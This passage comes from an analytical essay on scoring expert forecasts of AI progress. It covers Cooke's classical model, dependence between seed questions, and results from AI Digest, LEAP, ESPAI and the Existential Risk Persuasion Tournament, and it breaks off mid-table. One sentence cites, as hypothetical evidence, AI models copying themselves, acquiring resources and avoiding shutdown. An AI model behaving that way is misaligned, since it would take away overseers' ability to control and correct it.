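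Colson and Cooke reply that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. It always shifts weight towards whoever did worst on the removed seed. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts did equally well, so they should get equal weight, and the pool should give heads a 50% chance. But if the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails. The first expert then gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the reverse effect.

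This is a good reply. The bias should also affect the later tests, which remove two of ten seeds, but performance weighting still won most of them. Colson and Cooke add that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ a lot from those in the original studies, so part of the disagreement may come from computer code.

Ten seed questions may also be too few to measure calibration well. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (Bolger and Rowe, 2014) raised this among other objections to weighting, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020). Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two calibrations would take 1,546 judgments.

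Weighting doesn't need to detect differences that small, though. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) uses a simulation to compare a calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% of the time with ten, so ten seeds usually identify the better expert when the two differ this much.

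They are much less useful for judging whether one person is calibrated. The same overconfident expert has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05 on ten seeds. She has a 1.7% chance of the best possible result (1, 4, 4, 1), compared with 2.6% for a calibrated expert. If three quarters of a survey's respondents were this overconfident, about two thirds of those with the top score would be overconfident too.

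A reply to Bolger and Rowe's *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), published under the same title, objects that they ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. In *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe answer that only experiments will settle the question. They have a point, because the cross-validation results only show that doing well on some seed questions predicts doing well on others. The target questions are almost never answered in time to be included in the test.

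Clemen also asked whether the weights reward experts for reporting what they believe. With few seeds, they may not. Suppose the first researcher reports her 10% and 90% quantiles as her 5% and 95% ones. Cooke's simulation implies that her average calibration score on five seeds falls from 0.50 to 0.41. But if her probability distribution is a bell curve, her ranges become 22% narrower, which raises her information score from 0.55 to 0.76. The product rises from 0.28 to 0.31, so she gains weight by exaggerating her confidence. With more seeds, exaggerating lowers her calibration score further, and in the long run she does best by reporting what she believes. Cooke therefore calls the rule "asymptotically" proper.

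Cooke objects to scoring every question with a proper rule, such as the interval score, and adding up the results, because this can rank a badly calibrated expert above a well-calibrated one. In his example, two forecasters each give a chance of rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as she says at each probability. For the second, it never rains on days when she gives less than 50% and always rains when she gives more. A standard proper rule scores the first at 0.665 and the second at 0.835, where higher is better.

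But the second forecaster is more useful. Someone who took an umbrella whenever she said "55%" or more would never get wet or carry it for nothing. Her probabilities should have been closer to 0% and 100%, but people can easily correct for that once they notice the pattern. Nobody can correct the first forecaster's ignorance about which days will be wet. Proper scores do reward something besides calibration, as the example shows, but that is a poor reason to avoid them.

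### Is it worth the effort?

In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tried the classical model on 58 people who had forecast 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be found bleached in the next survey. The participants had been split into eight groups and had answered by email in the four-step format. The analysts converted their answers to 90% ranges.

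Only 23 of the 58 people scored above 0.05 on calibration. For the typical group, the product of calibration and information was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 and 0.60 with the two versions of performance weighting that use an optimised cut-off. The gain came from narrower forecasts, while calibration hardly changed. The gain is probably overstated, because the weights were set and tested on the same 13 questions.

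With optimised weights, some groups' best guesses were less accurate than the median participant's. Cooke (2008) says the goal is accurate and informative distributions, not point estimates, so this isn't a failure by the model's standard, but it does matter to a reader who only wants a date.

Hemming and colleagues conclude that weighting experts can help but isn't guaranteed to, and that whether it is worth the time and money depends on the decision. They had trouble even writing seed questions whose answers would be known within three to six months, although scientists monitor the reef closely. They see another benefit in these questions, which give decision-makers evidence about whether to trust the final forecast, even if the analyst weights everyone equally.

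Experts can also combine their views by talking. Williams and colleagues compared the classical model and equal weighting with SHELF, a procedure in which a facilitator helps experts discuss their individual distributions and agree on one. The experts were helping to plan a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. The study used a single panel. A meeting like this wouldn't work with ESPAI's thousands of respondents, but a small panel of AI experts could try it.

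### When all the seeds share a cause

The chi-squared calculation assumes that the seeds are independent, so that a surprise on one doesn't change the probability of a surprise on another. Suppose an AI researcher correctly believes that each year has a 5% chance of a breakthrough that would push all ten test scores above her 95% quantiles, and that nothing else could push any score that high. Each of those quantiles is then exactly right. But in a breakthrough year, all ten true values land in her highest bin, and her calibration score is less than one in a trillion because the calculation treats the single breakthrough as ten separate errors.

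Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulates how dependence between seeds affects the scores of calibrated experts. With independent seeds, about 5% of these experts scored below 0.05, as they should. With 100 strongly dependent seeds, 68% did. Adding seeds made the problem worse. At one moderately strong level of dependence, the share scoring below 0.05 rose from 10% with ten seeds to 26% with 30 and 62% with 100.

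The effect is worst for calibrated experts who know little. A well-informed expert has already allowed for part of the shared cause, so her remaining errors are less correlated. A generalist who honestly gives wide ranges is more exposed to the shared cause, and her estimates can lose their weight for reasons unrelated to her calibration.

Calleo measures the problem with a "design effect", the number of seeds divided by the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. Ten seeds with a design effect of 2 carry as much information as five independent seeds. The simplest correction is to divide each expert's statistic by the design effect before looking up the calibration score.

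| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic, design effect of 1 | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Statistic, design effect of 2 | 0.44 | 7.5 |
| Calibration score | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Weight | 89% | 11% |

(The weights use the same information scores as before, with no cut-off.)

The second researcher still looks worse, but the evidence against her is now much weaker. A little dependence between seeds is enough to weaken it this much. Under Calleo's formula, ten seeds have a design effect of about 2 if the correlation between each pair is around 0.3. This is the correlation between surprises, or how far the true values tend to land in the same part of an expert's distributions.

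More seeds can't fully make up for this. If every pair has a correlation of at least $\rho$, then for the 5%, 50% and 95% format the seeds are worth fewer than $3.684/\rho$ independent ones, however many there are. With a minimum correlation of 0.25, this upper bound is about 15. If all the correlations are exactly 0.25, ten seeds are worth about six independent ones and a hundred are worth about 11.

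Real studies seem to have this problem. One panel on political violence answered 21 seed questions, eight of which asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. Calleo estimates that the 21 seeds were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, though other reasonable assumptions give eight to 15. Before the correction, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, and one held 98% of the weight. After it, that expert's score rose to about 0.05 and the others' stayed near zero, so the panel as a whole still looks poorly calibrated.

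The correction would also weaken the finding that most experts fail. In 45 published studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05. If every study had a design effect of 2, that share would fall to 53%, which is still ten times the share expected if all the experts were calibrated.

Shared causes also weaken the evidence for performance weighting. Calleo points out that when an analyst randomly splits related seeds into two sets, the same surprise affects both. An expert who happened to be right about it does well both on the seeds that set her weight and on the seeds that test it. Some of the 42 wins in 49 studies could come from such luck. The shuffling test has a similar flaw. It spreads each expert's related errors across the panel, so the imaginary experts look more alike than real experts would even if none had lasting skill.

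The corrected scores didn't give better forecasts in Calleo's simulations. On new questions, weights without a cut-off had 14% to 19% less error than equal weights, and the original scores did about as well as the corrected ones or slightly better. The original scores were too low for every expert, but the experts marked down most were mainly those who deserved low scores. The optimised cut-off did more harm, reducing the advantage over equal weights to at most 6% and eliminating it in one case. An analyst who wants to use performance weights might therefore gain more from skipping the cut-off than from refining the calibration score.

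### Choosing seed questions for AI

AI surveys already use a crude form of performance weighting when they report forecasters with strong track records separately. Colson and Cooke say that selecting such "superforecasters" in an earlier tournament gave zero weight to 98% of the participants. In LEAP, using the superforecasters' median instead of the experts' would have made the forecast date of artificial general intelligence only three years earlier. But these superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly by forecasting current events, not AI.

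A classical model for AI would need seed questions from the field itself. According to Hemming and colleagues, a good seed question should draw on the same knowledge as the target question, have the same format, and be neither easy to guess nor hopelessly hard. Predictions are better than questions about the past, partly because people who answer remotely can look up past results. ESPAI's respondents answer online and unsupervised, so questions about old results would mainly test whether they looked up the answers.

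Next year's AI test scores meet most of these conditions because they are numbers, they arrive quickly and AI researchers know the subject. Their weakness is that one better model can raise the scores in coding, mathematics and science within the same week.

Suppose two researchers give equally wide ranges for ten test scores. One expects slow progress and gives 2060 as her median year for the laundry robot, while the other expects fast progress and gives 2035. Progress that year is unusually fast. Eight true values fall between the slow-progress researcher's 50% and 95% quantiles and two fall above her 95% quantile, so her calibration score is 0.002. For the fast-progress researcher, five fall on each side of her median, all inside her ranges, so she scores 0.55 and gets more than 99% of the weight. The pooled date for the robot moves to about 2035. If progress had been slow that year, the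 pooled date might have moved to 2060 instead.

If the test scores have a correlation of 0.6, the ten seed questions provide about as much information as three independent ones. Correcting the scores for this would leave the slow-progress researcher with 21% of the weight, which more fairly reflects the evidence from one year of fast progress.

An analyst could look for seeds with more varied causes. These are some possibilities:

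| Seed question about next year | Likely source of surprises |
|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test | New models |
| Best score on a mathematics test | The same new models |
| Number of household robots sold | Prices and factory output |
| Electricity used by data centres | Construction and power supply |
| Share of office workers who use AI every week | Employers and habits |

Replacing the mathematics test with one of the last three makes the set more independent, but takes it further from what machines will be able to do. Electricity forecasts may mostly show who follows the power industry. Hemming and colleagues say that nobody knows how distant a seed question can be before it stops predicting performance on the target question.

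Distance in time is at least as serious a problem. All these seeds test whether someone can judge uncertainty over the next twelve months. A researcher can do that well by looking at how much test scores moved in past years, without knowing anything about the obstacles robots will face in 2040. Her skill might carry over to long-run questions if she is generally good at admitting what she doesn't know, but the cross-validation studies can't show this, because their held-out questions were seeds too. Researchers can at least check how accurately people with different long-run views answer short-run questions.

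Weighting would be particularly difficult for ESPAI. With thousands of respondents and ten seed questions, many overconfident people would get excellent scores by luck, and their narrow ranges would then give them extra weight. Weighting would also add ten questions to a survey that most invited researchers already don't answer.

LEAP is better placed, since many of its monthly questions will have known answers. Its usual 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles create four bins, each of which should contain a quarter of the true values if the panellist is well calibrated. The same formula works with those shares, but it would reveal little about the tails, which matter most for AI risks and early arrival dates. A true value just above the 75% quantile counts the same as one far beyond anything the panellist thought possible.

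Even LEAP can't quickly distinguish skill from a lucky guess about how fast AI is moving. If nearly everyone's forecasts for a year are too low, the panel may be biased or the year may have been unusual, and Calleo notes that a single set of outcomes can't fully separate these explanations. Adding more years helps far more than adding questions about the same year. LEAP began in June 2025, so its resolved questions so far cover at most a year and a half of AI progress.

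## How have forecasts about AI fared against what happened?

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025, and 421 took part. They gave a best guess for each question they answered and could add an 80% range. The true values were known a year later, so these ranges can be scored like the ones about mountains and computer shipments.

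The respondents were not typical experts, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI's forecast of 2047.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges given | Hit rate |
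|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the human expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |
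| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 111 | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 111 | 73.0% |

About 702 of the 906 ranges (77%) contained the true value. That is close to the 80% target and much better than the 44% that IT professionals achieved with 90% ranges in McKenzie and colleagues' study. The rate was 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for the other two questions. Being able to extrapolate from earlier benchmark scores probably helped.

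A group's median forecast can be accurate even when some individual ranges miss the result. The median forecast for FrontierMath was less than a point off, but nearly a quarter of the ranges missed because many people had centred theirs on other values.

### Why 906 ranges are weak evidence

All 111 revenue ranges were scored against a single outcome, $30.4 billion, and the whole survey has only seven such outcomes. If the 906 ranges were independent, the 77% hit rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Treating each question's hit rate as one observation gives a margin of about ten points, so the group's long-run hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 87%. Even that range is too narrow, because the five benchmark scores tend to rise together.

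Some of the seven numbers are also uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. A correction raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after the analysis was written, so the 85.8% hit rate may be based on the old figure.

The ranges were also optional, and between 35% and 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid one. These people may have been the most careful or the keenest respondents. AI Digest could partly check this by comparing their best guesses with the best guesses of people who skipped the range. If the two groups were about equally accurate, there would be less reason to think that those who gave ranges knew more. The comparison still wouldn't show how wide a range the others would have given if they had been forced to.

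### News and an outdated number

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median among those who answered afterward was around 10% too high. The combined median of 40% was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it depended on how many people happened to answer before and after the news.

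The revenue question had a different problem, an outdated baseline. AI Digest told respondents that the three companies had annualised revenue of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of the year the total was about $6.4 billion.

If respondents had multiplied the number they saw, the outdated figure would explain part of their error. Their median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the outdated $4.7 billion. The same growth from the updated $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing around 40% of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates a smaller effect, because many respondents assumed in their written explanations that revenue would double or triple each year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. On either estimate, most of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in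 a year, which hardly anyone seems to have expected, even in a group that expected human-level AI by 2030.

Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected concern about technology to rise more than fourfold, but it rose by around half. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that well-known AI forecasters have generally done much better on technical progress than on politics and culture, where they can't just extend a trend line.

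AI Digest also asked respondents for the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, although the median forecast was only 30%. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

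### A tournament with older forecasts

Forecasts from before ChatGPT did worse. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score fell in the far right tail of their distributions.

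Some forecasters learned from this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the contest's second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were good, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at the 66th.

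In a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks made forecasts in 2022. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
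|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we read these figures as the chance of a result at least that good, any outcome given less than a 10% chance lies outside an 80% range. The superforecasters' ranges would then have missed three of the four results, while the experts' would have missed only the Olympiad result.

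All four outcomes depended on better language models, so they were likely to occur together. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000, but this treats the outcomes as independent and so exaggerates the superforecasters' overconfidence. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the joint probability could have been as high as 2.3%. The superforecasters' record is still bad at that figure, but much less so than at 3 in 100,000. For the experts, the same calculations give 1 in 500 and 8.6%.

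The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were again further off. The experts' greater optimism about technology therefore made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

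Individual participants were no more accurate than two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it didn't outperform the trend line. This gives some support to critics who doubt that expert opinion adds anything to extrapolation. However, many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple methods do well on those, but assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts of AI test scores.

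### Did accuracy go with particular long-run views?

In the tournament, the people who forecast the near future best did not agree about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, including the risk from AI. The accuracy results therefore don't help readers decide whom to believe about dates like 2050.

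The result was the same for timelines in AI Digest's survey. People who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, but individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is negligible.

Accurate benchmark forecasts don't favour a 2030 date for HLMI over a later one. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that one might naively conclude that AI is on track for 2030, because the group was about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030. But people with later dates did just as well on the same benchmarks. Someone can expect test scores to climb quickly and still think that high scores have little to do with replacing every worker.

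For now, nobody can choose a long-run date by checking whose short-run forecasts were most accurate. Neither result rules out short-run accuracy as a useful guide, though, because a year of benchmark scores, or a handful of AI questions among 38, may be too little to separate people with good judgment from people without it.

### LEAP's early results

LEAP's monthly surveys should produce a much longer record. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

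A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved, compared with roughly two in the median forecast. With so few problems, a model that solves five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The rules also favor lucky results, because the question resolves to the best score. According to the institute, the answer will be at least 33% even if models do worse on later sets of problems. The experts did underestimate progress, but by less than "five years early" suggests.

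Another question was about the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which the organisation METR measures by the time a human expert would need. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest tasks that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
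| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, that was already above the public's median for December and covered more than four fifths of the increase that the experts expected. Since the question asks for the longest time reached during the year, later models can only raise the answer. The May result therefore shows only that the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was unlikely to be much too high. The December result will show whether it was too low, and by how much.

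### A solved problem that may count as unsolved

LEAP's question about mathematics shows how much can depend on the rules. In 2025, panellists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and only one had been solved.

| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
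|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow, by showing that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents built on a strategy by two mathematicians in Madrid, and a computer checked the proof. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passes several proof-checkers, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved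 math’s most famous problem*.

So AI had solved two of the problems more than a year before the first deadline. But LEAP's question may still resolve to "No" for 2027. Murphy and colleagues wrote that it resolves to "No" without credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution has been found. If people did part of the work, a majority of five expert mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

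The Clay Institute accepts a solution only after a suitable outlet has published it, at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day of the announcement, the two years would not end until September 2028. The prizes were still unclaimed in early December 2026, as Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) notes, and OpenAI has said it won't seek one.

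The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who co-wrote the LEAP report, noticed the two-year rule while making his own forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He says finding the rule was satisfying because it let him forecast almost zero for 2027.

LEAP scores such forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the question resolves to "No", Mayland's 2% scores 0.0004 and the median expert's 10% scores 0.01. If it resolves to "Yes", the forecasts score 0.96 and 0.81. The wording could still allow a "Yes", since a report that a solution has been found isn't necessarily the same as a decision to award the prize. The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have said how it will interpret the rule.

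The answer for 2030 is uncertain too. A paper would have to appear by the end of 2028 for the two years to pass by the end of 2030. The Clay Institute also took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, and at that pace it would recognise the Navier–Stokes proof in 2033 or later.

Panellists gave low forecasts for different reasons. Many mentioned the waiting period in the Clay Institute's rules, while others argued that solving such problems takes deep new concepts that current AI can't produce. A reader who took the 10% as the experts' chance that AI would be able to solve such a problem by 2027 would therefore have misunderstood at least some of them.

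Good track records did not help here either. Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public on the panel who had been less accurate in earlier studies tended to give AI a higher chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The relationship was weak, but it was the opposite of what we would expect if past accuracy helped.

### Milestones from ESPAI

The clearest case from ESPAI also comes from mathematics. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by around the middle of the century. The task became feasible in 2026 at the latest, and possibly in 2025, because ESPAI counts a task as feasible if a lab could build a system to do it within a year.

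A respondent's 80% range could include 2026 only if she gave at least a 10% chance within about three years of the survey. The individual answers would show how many people did, but the HLMI answers allow a rough guess. In those, the typical wait for a 50% chance was four times the wait for a 10% chance. If the same ratio held here, a 50% date of 2050 would go with a 10% date of about 2030, and the typical range would have missed 2026.

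Other milestones are harder to judge. The 2023 forecast gave each of two tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. Current models can very probably do both, but nobody recorded the month in which either became feasible. The month matters because, with the same proportions as before, a 50% date in 2028 implies a 10% date around early 2025. Arrival in late 2025 would therefore be a hit, and arrival in mid-2024 would be a miss.

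Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive can't be scored yet. The combined forecast gave a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive by 2027, so its absence by then would not show whether the forecast was right.

### Have forecasters generally been too slow?

Most of these misses were underestimates of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and that AI experts had expected somewhat slower progress. The leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Developments they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

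Some detailed forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described rapid progress towards superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as it had predicted. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. They later revised the figure to about 75%, or 16 months.

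The right correction for past errors therefore depends on whose forecasts are being corrected. Moving every date earlier would have made the superforecasters' answers more accurate but *AI 2027* less accurate. Even for groups whose forecasts have so far been too late, the list of milestones that arrived early overstates the error.

### Only milestones that have arrived can be scored

The exaggeration comes from scoring date forecasts too soon. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert gives each of 100 unrelated milestones a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Her 80% range for each milestone runs from year 5 to year 50. The table shows what an analyst would find by checking only the milestones that have arrived. The figures for years 3 and 10 come from a gamma curve through her first two answers.

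| Years after the survey | Milestones that have arrived | Inside her range | Apparent hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 24 | 14 | 58% |
| 20 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 50 | 90 | 80 | 89% |
| No limit | 100 | 80 | 80% |

After three years she seems to have got everything wrong, always by predicting too late a date. But five early arrivals out of 100 is what she predicted. Her apparent hit rate later rises above 80%, because the milestones that will arrive after her intervals end haven't arrived yet.

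ESPAI's mathematics milestone is an early arrival of this kind, but it is no evidence of bias by itself. It is one of 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, and about four of those should arrive before their 10% dates even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A dozen early arrivals would be evidence of bias, though weaker evidence if they all followed from the same advance in AI.

The Olympiad question in the tournament has the same weakness. Participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, so by 2025 the answer could only be an early year or "not yet". Without that question, the average probability that superforecasters gave to what happened rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average rises from 24.6% to 30%. Progress still looks faster than both groups expected, but by a little less.

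Questions about a quantity on a fixed date avoid the problem. AI Digest asked for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and there would be a score whether progress was fast or slow. Overestimates and underestimates of progress therefore become visible at the same time, which is one reason to trust the 77% more than any list of milestones that came sooner than expected.

Analysts can also score date forecasts fairly if they include the milestones that haven't arrived. They compare the average probability that experts gave for the milestones arriving by a certain year with the share that did. If the average was 30%, about 30% of the milestones should have arrived by that year. Half of the respondents to ESPAI's first survey, in 2016, gave probabilities for ten years ahead, so 2026 is the first year when analysts could make this comparison for the whole list of milestones.

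## Do ranges help when the question is the chance of a catastrophe?

If the laundry robot arrives in 2040, anyone can check that the researcher's range of 2030 to 2050 contains the true year. Suppose a survey also asks her for the probability that AI causes human extinction, and she answers "between 1% and 20%". Nobody can check that range the same way, because AI will either cause extinction or it won't. Expressed as a percentage, the outcome would be 100% or 0%, and both lie outside her range.

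Single probabilities are easier to score than ranges, at least in batches. If an expert gives 5% to each of 200 unrelated events and ten of them happen, she looks well calibrated. If she gives "1% to 20%" to each, any total from two to 40 fits her ranges, and "0% to 100%" would fit any result. Nobody can collect such a batch for extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) report in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that good stand-ins for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

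### What "1% to 20%" could mean

The researcher may mean that her probability could move as she learns more. She would say 5% today, but she can imagine a year of study taking her down to 1% or up to 20%. The range adds information that the 5% alone leaves out. Someone might give 50% both to a coin landing heads and to one of two unfamiliar boxers winning a match, but seeing the boxers could change the second number a lot.

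A study by the Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of such a range. It brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and others sceptical. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The sceptics put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.1%. They would raise that to 1% if an independent body concluded by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They thought there was about a 1% chance that a body would conclude this.

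The rest follows from arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's possible future probabilities must average out to her present one, because if she expected to end up higher, she should already be higher. So without such a finding the sceptics should drop slightly, to about 0.09%:

$$0.01\times 1\% + 0.99\times 0.091\% \approx 0.1\%.$$

Their range, for this one piece of evidence, is 0.09% to 1%.

The range depends on which evidence the expert has in mind. It may be narrow if she imagines reading one more report, but it runs from 0% to 100% if she imagines learning everything, since she would then know whether the catastrophe happens. A survey would have to name the evidence or the date. An official who has to act today should use 0.1% whatever the range, so the range helps him only if he can wait or pay for research.

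Such ranges can also be narrow when people disagree widely. The worried group in the study put the risk at 25%. Karger reports that participants expected the most informative short-term question to close only about one percentage point of the gap by 2030. Each side could therefore honestly give a narrow range that does not overlap the other's.

The researcher may instead mean that she has no single number, even for today, like many of the older Americans whom Giustinelli and colleagues asked about dementia. Philosophers call this imprecise probability, and one way to interpret it is through the bets she would accept. She would bet on the event at odds that imply less than 1%, bet against it at odds that imply more than 20%, and refuse any bet in between. Answering "5%" would suggest that she had a reason to prefer 5% to 4%, when she has none.

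But she has no better grounds for choosing 1% and 20% as her limits than for choosing 5% as her estimate. Refusing bets in between can also cost her money. Suppose her range is for a large disease outbreak. One ticket costs $10 and pays $100 if the outbreak happens, and another costs $88 and pays $100 if it doesn't. Each is a good buy at one end of her range and a bad buy at the other, so she may turn down both, even though buying the pair guarantees a $2 profit. Her defenders can reply that she would notice this and buy both. That solves the betting problem, but it doesn't help an official who must decide whether to adopt a rule that is worth adopting only if the risk exceeds 10%, because a range of 1% to 20% is consistent with either decision.

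For a survey, a range is therefore more useful if it means "this is how far I might move" than if it means "I don't know exactly", because researchers can partly test the first meaning. They could ask an expert for an 80% range for the probability she will give in a year, and then ask her for that probability a year later. She could make sure it falls within her range by repeating her original estimate, so the test would work best if she had to read something new in between.

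Some surveys ask for confidence separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. After the talk, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development. Attendees also said how confident they were. These answers need interpretation too, because someone who says she is "very confident in 70%" could mean that no argument will move her or that she has thought about it a lot.

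### ESPAI's extinction questions

ESPAI respondents give three points on each timeline but only one probability for extinction. In 2023, each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The counts and shares come from Grace and colleagues.

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
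|---|---|---|---|
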